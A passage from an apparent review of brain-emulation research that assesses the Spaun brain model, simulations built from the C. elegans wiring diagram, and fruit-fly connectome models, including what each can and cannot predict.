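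Binding also lets Spaun answer questions about a list. It can unbind a position to get the digit there, or unbind a digit to get its position. To find a pattern, Spaun treats the relation between two lists as another vector. If V1 represents 0014 and V2 represents 14, unbinding V1 from V2 gives a transformation T that turns V1 into V2. Spaun averages T over several examples and applies the average to a new list, such as 0074. It does this without changing any connections.

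### The eight tasks

The table gives the results for all eight tasks in the original paper and the group's related publications.

| Task | Example | Spaun | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Copy a handwritten 2 in its own style | Usually reproduced loops and slants | No score given |
| Digit recognition | Write the digit in the image | 94% correct | People about 98%, chance 10% |
| Gambling | Choose among three options with changing odds | Learned to favour the better option | Activity in the striatum resembled that of rats |
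| List memory | Repeat 0 1 5 8 7 3 | More accurate at the start and end of a list | 17 of 22 human averages within the model's range |
| Counting | Start at 3 and count 5 more | 419 milliseconds per step | People 344 ± 135 milliseconds |
| Question answering | Give the second number in a list | More accurate near the start and end | A prediction, with no human data |
| Rapid variable creation | 0014→14, 0094→94, 0074→? | Completed the pattern in about 2 seconds | Similar to human speed |
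| Fluid reasoning | 1, 11, 111; 4, 44, 444; 5, 55, ? | 88% correct after an adjustment | People 89%, chance 13% |

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. For example, the human score for digit recognition comes from a study of digits in a US Postal Service database, while Spaun was tested on images from another collection, MNIST.

The fluid-reasoning task resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The human score covers only the 5 of the test's 36 problems that depend on the kind of rule Spaun can infer. Eliasmith calls Spaun's score "match-adjusted", presumably because people choose from several possible answers while Spaun has to write its own. Spaun can solve one kind of problem from the test about as well as people do, which is much less than human-level general reasoning.

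The list-memory comparison is more informative. Each new copy of Spaun has randomly chosen neuron parameters, so the group could run 40 copies for each list length and treat them like 40 participants. The group compared their accuracy at each position with human results for lists of four to seven digits. The match was good but not perfect, with 17 of the 22 human averages falling within the model's 95 percent confidence intervals. If the model were exactly right, only about one should fall outside by chance, or somewhat more because the human averages are uncertain too.

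In the gambling task, a simulated dopamine signal strengthens or weakens connections from the cortex to the striatum, depending on the reward. *Learning to select actions with spiking neurons in the basal ganglia* (Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith, 2012) compared this mechanism with data from rodents and found a good match in both behaviour and spike patterns. This is the only one of the eight tasks in which Spaun's connections change, and the changes did not harm its performance on the other seven. That is a modest success, because learning a new skill can easily disrupt old ones when tasks share parts of a network.

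### What Spaun cannot do

Spaun can perform several tasks flexibly, which is the highest level in the ranking of abilities, but only tasks that its builders prepared for. According to Eliasmith, Spaun can't learn a completely new task, and its concepts are mostly limited to the digits 0 to 9. It also can't move its eye or shift its attention to control its input.

Semantic pointers can represent many more concepts than Spaun's small vocabulary contains. Crawford (2014) used about 2.5 million spiking neurons to encode 114,000 concepts and their relations from WordNet, a database of English words. This is on the scale of a human vocabulary, but storing many concepts is much easier than using them in many different tasks.

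Spaun was also slow. In 2012, a computer needed hours to simulate one second of its activity.

Spaun leaves out many brain areas, and the ones it includes have too few neurons and perform only some of their known functions. Its neurons also don't always fire as variably as real ones.

### Following instructions

The group soon began to relax the limit on tasks. Choo and Eliasmith (2013), in *General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model*, built a separate model of 318,870 neurons that could hold rules in memory, such as "If you see a 1, then push button A". Because the rules were patterns of activity instead of fixed connections, an experimenter could replace them without rebuilding the model. The model took 77 milliseconds longer to choose between two responses than to make a single known response, which is consistent with human results. Stewart and Eliasmith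 (2013), in *Parsing Sequentially Presented Commands in a Large-Scale Biologically Realistic Brain Model*, enabled a simplified Spaun to interpret commands such as WRITE THREE.

Spaun 2.0 combined instruction following with the original tasks. Choo's *Spaun 2.0* describes a version with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. It remembers lists and completes patterns better than the original, processes colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and can adapt its arm movements to unfamiliar forces.

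*How to build a brain* (Eliasmith, 2023) describes a run that the instructions made possible. Spaun inferred from a few examples that it should add two to each number. Given another list, 4, 7, 2, it reported that the second number was 7, then applied the pattern to the whole list and wrote 6, 9, 4. Finally, it added two to the position it had been asked about, which was also two, and wrote 4. Spaun had to carry results from one step to the next, which the original version could not do in this general way.

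This is a significant improvement, because a person can now specify a sequence of steps that the designers didn't plan. The steps still come from a small vocabulary that the designers built in. Spaun can combine adding, storing and answering questions in new ways, but it can't acquire an operation that none of its modules can perform.

### More detailed neurons

Markram dismissed Spaun because its neurons were so simple, saying, "It's not a brain model". In *BioSpaun* (2016), Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo responded by replacing some of them with neurons that each had 20 compartments and nine kinds of ion channel, about as complex as those in Blue Brain's 2015 circuit. They put the new neurons in the last visual area and in part of the frontal cortex that keeps track of the current task.

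Spaun still recognised 94 percent of digits, and the researchers observed no change on the other tasks they tested, so they found no sign that these tasks needed the extra detail. But their method also made the extra detail unlikely to improve the results. They adjusted the strength of each synapse according to its distance from the cell body, so that the signals arriving there would be roughly the same as in the simple model. Spaun then computed the same functions as before. A circuit designed to use interactions within the dendrites might have benefited from the new neurons.

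The detailed neurons did make new experiments possible. The researchers simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire. Blocking half the channels in the visual area hardly affected digit recognition, but blocking 72 percent reduced it to chance. The frontal area was more sensitive. With about 20 percent of its channels blocked, Spaun often failed to produce any answer in the counting task. In the list task, it began to write but stopped early, and after two items its accuracy was at chance.

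Both failures happened because the frontal neurons lost their record of the task before Spaun finished it. The effects followed from the change to the ion channels and the design of the rest of the model, not from a rule for how the poison should affect counting or lists. It is unknown whether real brains fail in the same way, since the researchers had not tested these predictions in animals.

### Work in 2026

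Researchers still use Spaun's methods, mostly for more specialised models. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) applies them to the store of words people use to speak and listen. *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (2026) deals with coordinating an arm and a walking body, and draws on earlier work, including Spaun and its model of the basal ganglia.

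In *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026) argue that most anatomically realistic whole-brain models still perform no cognitive functions, while most networks that perform them have little biological realism. Spaun was meant to close this gap. The paper proposes models that take their large-scale wiring from measured connectomes, have realistic activity even without a task, and learn many tasks through training. Spaun meets part of this description, but its designers calculated its connections from the functions they wanted it to perform.

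### Design or biology?

Eliasmith and colleagues call the NEF a "neural compiler", which helps explain where Spaun's ability comes from. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a particular processor can run. If the program sorts names alphabetically, the ability to sort comes from the programmer's method, even though the processor carries it out. Similarly, Spaun's neurons carry out routing rules and vector operations that its designers chose. The designers took the binding method from Tony Plate's earlier work on representing concepts with vectors, not from examining a circuit in the brain.

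The way the group added two new tasks supports this view, because in both cases someone worked out how to perform the task and built the method into Spaun. To make Spaun copy a digit's style, the designers supplied five drawing movements for each digit, calculated connections that would choose or blend them according to the image, and added a single routing rule. To make it complete patterns, they added a module that computes the transformation between two memory stores, along with rules for using it.

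The NEF can also turn a very wide range of theories into spiking networks, including a mistaken theory of memory, as long as the calculations are simple enough for the available neurons. That Spaun runs on neurons is therefore little evidence that brains use circular convolution. Spaun shows that the theory is sufficient for these tasks, but the theory's detailed predictions provide a stronger test.

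Although Spaun's abilities were mostly designed, its visual hierarchy learned its features from images, and its gambling circuit learns from rewards. Eliasmith also says that a biologically plausible learning rule could have set the other connections, but that his group calculated them because this was more efficient. But if the designers chose what each module had to learn, most of the understanding would still come from them. Spaun does not explain how a brain could develop these modules by itself.

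Spaun's timing and errors are the best evidence that biology contributed something. Four parameters, all neurotransmitter time constants, govern the dynamics of its responses across the tasks. The group took them from measurements and did not adjust them to fit the behaviour. Spaun nevertheless counts at a speed within the human range, and its reaction times become more variable as it counts further, as people's do. An ordinary program need not take longer to add 4 and 3 than to add 4 and 1.

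Noise also builds up with each operation that neurons perform, as Gosmann and Eliasmith (2016) point out in *Optimizing Semantic Pointer Representations for Symbol-Like Processing*. A list becomes harder to read after several operations, so accuracy falls as lists get longer. The designers did not program Spaun to forget the middle of a list or specify how often it should make mistakes there.

Still, the neurons do not account for all of this. The human range for counting is wide, and any speed between 209 and 479 milliseconds per step would have fallen within it. Interference between items also occurs in the vector arithmetic itself, as the small example showed, so a program without neurons would have it too. Spaun's list memory came from an earlier model by the same group that already made more errors in the middle of a list. The designers did not program those errors, but they chose a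 mechanism they knew would produce them. Running the same vector operations with and without neurons and comparing the errors would help separate the two causes.

Because Spaun's designers began with an understanding of each task, its success doesn't test the hybrid path's central assumption. A model of macaque cortex by Mejias and colleagues, which Senden and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing it. The model has 30 areas, with connections based on tracing studies, and it can sustain activity that serves as a working memory without training on a task. But repeating a list, as Spaun does, also requires a way to bind digits to positions, a way to read them back and a rule for when to respond.

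## Why has the worm's complete wiring diagram not produced a working worm?

Spaun's designers derived its connections from the tasks they wanted it to perform, but modellers of the nematode worm *C. elegans* can start from real connections, because biologists published a map of its nervous system in 1986. Its 302 neurons are few enough for an ordinary home computer to simulate. Yet no model reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes crawling in both directions, turning, following chemical and temperature gradients, sleeping, and learning to associate smells with food or harm. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sums up the critics' view as "Still no convincing digital worm" and imagines them asking how anyone could hope to simulate something bigger.

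The wiring diagram took 15 years to make. White and colleagues traced the neurons by hand on printed electron microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this map is a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. But other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms, so flaws in the original are unlikely to be the main obstacle to simulating the worm.

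### What the worm models can do

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, set out to build the first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm. More than 90 people in 16 countries contributed, with no central funding. One of its programs simulates the neurons and muscles, and another simulates the body and the fluid around it.

Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *OpenWorm* that the combined programs could make the body move. But the team set the neurons' voltages manually, and the software then calculated how the muscles would respond and how the body would bend. Signals went only from neurons to body, so nothing the worm touched could affect its nervous system. Its crawling is good evidence that the muscle and body models work, but very weak evidence about the wiring.

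The team also had recordings for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other animals. Sarma and colleagues judged the level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) praise OpenWorm but conclude that "Data was the limiting factor all along." OpenWorm's volunteers could not have inferred the missing neuron properties from the worm's movements, because many different combinations of those properties produce the same behaviour.

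In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which connects a simulated brain, body and environment in a closed loop. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model has 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, as real worms do.

Much of this trained connectome model had to be fitted or assumed. The team checked five neuron models against electrical recordings and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. These adjustments were not constrained by which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

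The researchers compared how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The program had adjusted the synapses to reproduce the worms' activity, so this error measures the model's fit rather than its ability to predict.

When the team removed the synapses or gap junctions, the simulated worm had trouble moving forwards. The network needs connections, but without a control in which they are rewired, this experiment can't show that it needs the worm's particular ones.

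Another model, modWorm, includes the complete connectome and feedback from the body. According to *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, it crawls forwards or backwards in response to suitable stimulation. These models are advances, but they reproduce a small part of what a worm does. Schons calls the behaviour of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm "limited and often inaccurate".

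### What the wiring diagram leaves out

When researchers remapped the worm in 2019, they had to use each synapse's size as a substitute for its strength. It can also be unclear whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron called AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical but excites it with another.

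The diagram also lacks the neurons' dynamics. Most worm neurons are thought to vary their voltage smoothly rather than spike, so a modeller can't simply use the standard integrate-and-fire equation for all of them. Some neurons process separate signals in different parts of the same cell. Unlike most connectomes, the worm's maps include gap junctions, but they often miss some.

Neuromodulation is a bigger gap. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel beyond the synapse, and none of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed included them. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes a 2026 MIT study of tyramine, another neuromodulator, which helps the worm switch between states. Worms without it got stuck in reverse or failed to complete a turn.

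Finally, the map does not show how experience changes synapses, so a model based on it alone can't learn. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring" that runs in a single state under assumed dynamics.

Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections. Since both can crawl and feed, many individual connections probably aren't essential for those behaviours.

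### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

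In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond than distant ones, so the wiring diagram helped predict responses. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no meaningful response.

A signal can also take indirect routes, so the researchers needed a prediction that included every path through the network. They built a simulation with synaptic strengths from the connectome, signs estimated from gene activity and standard assumptions about timing. Its predictions of the measured responses were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair (the R² score was below zero, where 1 is a perfect match). When the researchers let a program choose the best strength and sign for each existing connection,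 the match improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that had a defect in this kind of signalling, and the results were somewhat closer to the anatomical predictions. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate entirely outside synapses, some in less than a second.

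The experiment has limits. Before the researchers immobilised them, the engineered worms moved at about a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their nervous systems may not have been typical. Stimulating one neuron at a time also can't show what happens when several inputs arrive together. If the simulation's assumptions about timing were wrong, the wiring would look less informative than it is. But the researchers measured RID's effects and the lack of response between some wired pairs directly, without relying on the simulation.

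Later modelling studies have used the map as a benchmark. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) repeats the stimulation experiment in a simulation of a core group of neurons that help choose between forward and backward crawling. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) uses a model based on the wiring to sort neurons into groups that are active together. These groups differ meaningfully from those in the measured map, although the two datasets don't contain exactly the same neurons. The model has no signalling outside the synapses, which may explain some of the difference. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* now includes the measurements by Randi and colleagues among the data for validating OpenWorm's simulation.

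The worm may be unusually hard to model despite its small size. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which works well over very short distances but may be slower or weaker in a larger brain. Fly models (see the next section) have made some correct predictions from wiring despite many of the same gaps.

### One wiring diagram, many behaviours

Haspel and colleagues quote a 2013 remark by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that one can't simply go from a wiring diagram "to the dynamics of even two neurons".

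Suppose neurons A and B excite each other, and a connectome gives the exact strength of both connections, w = 0.5. What it doesn't give is each neuron's gain, g, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to its input. At each step, the neurons' activities a and b follow this rule, up to a maximum of 100 spikes a second:

a(t+1) = g · w · b(t), b(t+1) = g · w · a(t)

A brief stimulus starts both neurons at 10 spikes a second. If g is 1.6, each step multiplies their activity by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it falls to 8, then 6.4, and is down to about 1 after ten steps. If g is 2.4, each step multiplies it by 1.2, so it rises to 12, then 14.4, reaches 100 after 13 steps and stays there. The same wiring can therefore let the activity die away or sustain it as a crude memory of the stimulus, depending on the gain.

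A recording of A alone could settle the question. If its activity goes from 10 to 12 in one step, g × 0.5 must be 1.2, so A's gain is 2.4. If B has a different gain, the modeller can find it from A's next step, because by then B's response has reached A. The modeller can do this only because the wiring diagram shows how A and B are connected.

In larger networks too, a fixed wiring diagram is often compatible with many different dynamics, as *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) notes in a review of this work. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how recordings narrow the possible dynamics. They used a simulated "teacher" network in place of a real brain. A second, "student" network had the same connections but did not start with the teacher's gains or other single-neuron properties.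 They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

With recordings from only a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others far better than chance. Without the wiring diagram, the method failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the network's dimensionality, roughly the number of independent patterns in its activity, rather than its size. For example, if the activity of thousands of neurons mostly follows three patterns, a few well-chosen recordings might be enough. The results held for several networks, including two based on fly connectomes.

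This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build from a connectome, because the map is very useful, though not sufficient. But the student had its teacher's complete wiring and lacked only certain properties of each neuron. A real worm also sends signals that are missing from the map, and no choice of gains will fully compensate for them.

Without using the wiring diagram, Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, but could predict neural activity for only up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

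### Why copying worked for a microprocessor

Engineers have copied a complicated information-processing device, a microprocessor, from pictures of its wiring. The chip came from Atari's games console and is nearly identical to the 6502 used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and used software and manual work to identify all 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. The resulting simulation can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

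Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, but a careless researcher might conclude from the results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". None of the methods came close to explaining how the processor works, even though the researchers had a perfect copy of it.

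The chip is therefore an example of copying without understanding the whole, which is the aim of the hybrid path. But the copy worked because engineers already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. The chip has only one type of transistor, and it responds in the same way every time. Neurons are far more complicated and variable, and researchers don't know how most of the worm's neurons respond to their inputs. The copy of the chip was also complete. Leaving out just one of those 1,560 transistors would have produced a machine that couldn't run any of the three games.

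Haspel and colleagues propose to measure the missing information directly by stimulating the worm's neurons alone and in combination while recording all the others. They estimate that one automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. The resulting model would have to reproduce crawling, feeding, egg-laying and other basic behaviours. Their initial list of behaviours leaves out learning because the recordings would last only minutes.

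## What can the fly's wiring predict when it is run without training?

The fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as *C. elegans*, but models that run its wiring without training have correctly predicted which neurons make it extend its mouthparts, clean its antennae or move its legs rhythmically.

### Three wiring maps

Besides its brain, a fly has a nerve cord of about 20,000 neurons, which contains the circuits that move the legs and wings. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back.

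In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and colleagues describe FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain. The map does not include the nerve cord, though they concede that one could reasonably expect a connectome to include it. A modeller can use FlyWire to follow a signal from the taste neurons to the muscles of the mouthparts, but can follow commands for walking only as far as the neck.

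Two newer maps each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes BANC, a map of a female. A team of 155 people spent about three and a half years correcting the software's tracing. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes MaleCNS, a map of a male. MaleCNS has more neurons than any earlier brain map, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

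| Map | Covers | Neurons | Synapses | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, female | Brain | About 140,000 | About 50 million | *Nature*, 2024 |
| BANC, female | Brain and nerve cord | About 156,000 at least roughly proofread | About 36 million between mapped cells | *Nature*, June 2026 |
| MaleCNS, male | Brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | 125 million | *Cell*, September 2026 |

The synapse counts differ mainly because some teams detected and assigned synapses more completely than others. In BANC, for example, Bates and colleagues had identified the neurons on both sides of only 18 percent of the synapses they detected. These differences affect simulations because modellers use the number of synapses to set the strength of each connection.

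### A brain model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a FlyWire release with 127,400 neurons into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron obeys two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the combined effect of its recent inputs, both in millivolts. The voltage moves towards V_rest + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, while g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so the inputs must raise the voltage by 7 millivolts to trigger a spike. After a spike, the voltage returns to rest, and the neuron can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

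When neuron j spikes, it changes g in each downstream neuron i after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The size of the change is:

w_ji = s_j · n_ji · 0.275 mV

The number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i is n_ji, and s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The sign depends on the neuron's transmitter, which software predicted from electron microscope images. The researchers treated neurons predicted to release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.

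Suppose a resting neuron receives spikes through n excitatory synapses at the same instant, so that g jumps to 0.275n. It may seem that 26 synapses would be enough, since 26 × 0.275 is just over 7. But g fades much faster than the voltage can follow it. Solving the equations gives the voltage t milliseconds after the spikes arrive:

v(t) − V_rest = (0.275n / 3) · (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage change peaks after about 9 milliseconds, when each synapse has contributed 0.0433 millivolts. Reaching the threshold therefore takes about 162 synapses (7 / 0.0433).

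Sustained input needs fewer synapses to reach the threshold, because the effects of successive spikes add up. If each of n synapses delivers 100 spikes a second, g averages 0.275n × 100 × 0.005, or 0.1375n. About 51 synapses are enough to bring the average voltage to the threshold.

All the values except 0.275 came from earlier models and recordings. The researchers set that one so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis (the fly's extendable mouthpart), at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar is therefore partly a result of that fitting. But a single number shared by every synapse can't determine which other neurons take part in the response, so the predictions about those neurons are a real test of the model.

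### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Every neuron in the model is silent until the researchers stimulate some of them. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the fly, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The response therefore depends on which connections are strong, but the shuffle was too coarse to show how precise the pattern has to be.

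For a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. That figure applies only to this experiment, though it is sometimes cited as the model's overall accuracy. It also makes the model look better than it is, because most types have no effect. Guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 percent. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, with only one false alarm.

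Of the 164 predictions the researchers could check, 91 percent agreed with experiments, or 84 percent if the light-activation experiment is left out. Some of these checks used existing results. For example, earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly showed all ten responding to sugar and eight activating MN9. Flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar, but the model identified only three of these five.

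The model's most convincing prediction contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helps attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed MN9, but unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they could not block the response to strong sugar. When researchers activated the Ir94e neurons in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one, as the model had predicted.

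The team also tested the model on grooming, using the same value for synaptic strength. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger antennal cleaning. One group makes 103 synapses onto it and the other makes 78, so someone reading the map might expect both to activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's input, an effect that was hard to see from the direct connections.

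Some of the model's failures have likely explanations. In flies, activating a neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps because it silences another inhibitory neuron. That can't happen in the model, where the other neuron is already silent. The model also missed the role of Usnea, another neuron type. The researchers suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Disabling a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those cells impaired feeding, as silencing Usnea does.

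The predictions remained mostly accurate after moderate changes to the model's one free parameter. Raising or lowering it by 30 percent, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced accuracy to 88 or 85 percent. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory in the model, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

### A circuit for the rhythm of walking

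Walking requires a rhythm, and the nerve cord can produce one without the brain, since a headless fly can walk. Biologists call a circuit that turns steady input into rhythmic output a central pattern generator. Until recently, no one had identified the neurons that form one for walking in any animal.

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for such a circuit in an earlier map of a male fly's nerve cord. They simulated 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs. Some neurons in the cord don't spike, so the team represented each neuron by its firing rate.

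The map doesn't give a neuron's gain, threshold, maximum firing rate or time constant, so the researchers ran the simulations many times, each time drawing these values at random from plausible ranges. A result that kept appearing was unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of values.

Researchers gave steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn, and only 37 produced clearly rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons. One of these was DNg100, which biologists already knew could start walking even in headless flies. It also produced rhythms in a simulation based on a female's nerve cord.

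To find the source of the rhythm, the team removed neurons one by one, putting back any whose loss stopped it. In 62 percent of 1,024 runs on the male map, this left the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1).

DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2 through 539 synapses. E2 then excites I1, which inhibits both E1 and E2. As their activity falls, I1 loses its input and stops inhibiting them, so DNg100 can excite E1 again. The cycle repeats for as long as DNg100 stays active. None of the three neurons can oscillate by itself in the model, so the rhythm comes from their connections. The same circuit appears at all six legs.

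The simulations also predicted that DNb08, a type of descending neuron with no known function, would produce rhythmic leg movements. When the researchers activated it in headless flies, the legs moved like those of an insect searching for a foothold. The simulations predicted that stimulating DNg100 more strongly would speed up the rhythm, and headless flies did step faster.

The model doesn't produce a complete walk. The left and right legs aren't coordinated, and some important leg muscles receive no rhythmic signal. The model's rhythm has about the same frequency as a real fly's steps, but this match depends on the range of time constants that the researchers chose. They lacked the genetic tools to silence E1 or E2 in living flies, so they could not directly test whether flies need them to walk.

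The study later appeared in *Nature*. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that Salil Bidaye's group independently traced a five-neuron walking circuit that shares one neuron with the three-neuron circuit. Two of the five neurons also belong to the circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for DNb08. The overlap is encouraging, but neither group knows exactly why the circuits differ.

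### Fifteen pathways in a second map

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues tested whether the approach works more widely. They ran BANC with the equations and parameters from the 2024 brain model, without adjusting them. They first stimulated 15 pathways whose functions biologists had already studied, and later put the network in a simulated body.

The researchers wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Stimulating a pathway had to activate or suppress its target as expected from the animal. The effect also had to fall by more than half in a rewired network that kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections.

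| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar activating MN9; bitter suppressing it; two combinations of visual neurons activating the escape neuron; two steering pathways; a command for front-leg grooming |
| Passed in part or with changes (4) | The escape neuron's output; a third steering pathway; commands for forward and backward walking |
| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs activating MN9; one set of visual neurons activating the escape neuron alone; visual pathways for retreat and courtship |

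A circuit copied only from the wiring map can fail because of a small omission, as the fly's escape pathway shows. Visual neurons that detect an approaching object activate the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump. In the simulation, the giant fibre fired about 45 times a second, but the motor neuron for the jump stayed silent. In a real fly, gap junctions carry much of the signal between the two neurons, but BANC shows only their chemical synapses, 13 across both sides of the body. The motor neuron began to respond when the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

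Minnick and colleagues found that a pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input synapses. For example, the sugar pathway supplies 7.6 percent of MN9's input through 38 intermediate neurons. Seven pathways that supplied 0.03 percent or less did not work.

This is a useful rule of thumb for the neurons tested, but it probably won't apply to every neuron. The equations use the number of synapses and how often they are active, not their share of the total. If a neuron has 1,000 input synapses, 2 percent is only 20. By the same calculation as before, each would have to deliver about 255 spikes a second to bring the average voltage to the threshold.

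Several of the successful results are also fragile. The free parameter had been set so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would strongly activate MN9 in FlyWire. In BANC, MN9 stayed silent at that rate and fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times. Water-sensing neurons, which activated MN9 in the earlier model, no longer did so. BANC's less complete synapse detection may be responsible. A parameter value that works with one map may need adjusting for another.

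Real brains are also never silent. When the researchers gave every neuron random input averaging two spikes a second, the sugar response no longer passed the test. Without this background activity, the two steering pathways that passed had met the criterion by increasing activity in the leg motor neurons on the side of the stimulated neuron, but in the simulated body this turns the fly the wrong way. With background activity, one of them reduced activity on that side, as it does in real flies, but the effect fell just short of the required size.

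### An odour code that was too dense

The network had more serious trouble with smell. In a fly, signals from the smell receptors pass through a region called the antennal lobe to the Kenyon cells, which belong to the brain's main centre for learning about odours. A typical odour activates only 5 to 10 percent of these cells. Because different odours activate mostly different cells, the fly can learn to avoid one odour without avoiding them all.

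In BANC, each of two test odours activated 68 percent of the Kenyon cells. The most active 5 percent for each odour overlapped by 90 percent. About two-thirds of the cells kept firing after the smell input stopped.

Most of the problem came from a feedback loop in the antennal lobe. Local neurons that release acetylcholine excite the neurons that carry odour signals onwards, and those neurons excite the local neurons back. In a real fly, much of this excitation passes through gap junctions, and inhibition between the lobe's odour channels is stronger than excitation. The model treats every chemical synapse of these local neurons as fully excitatory.

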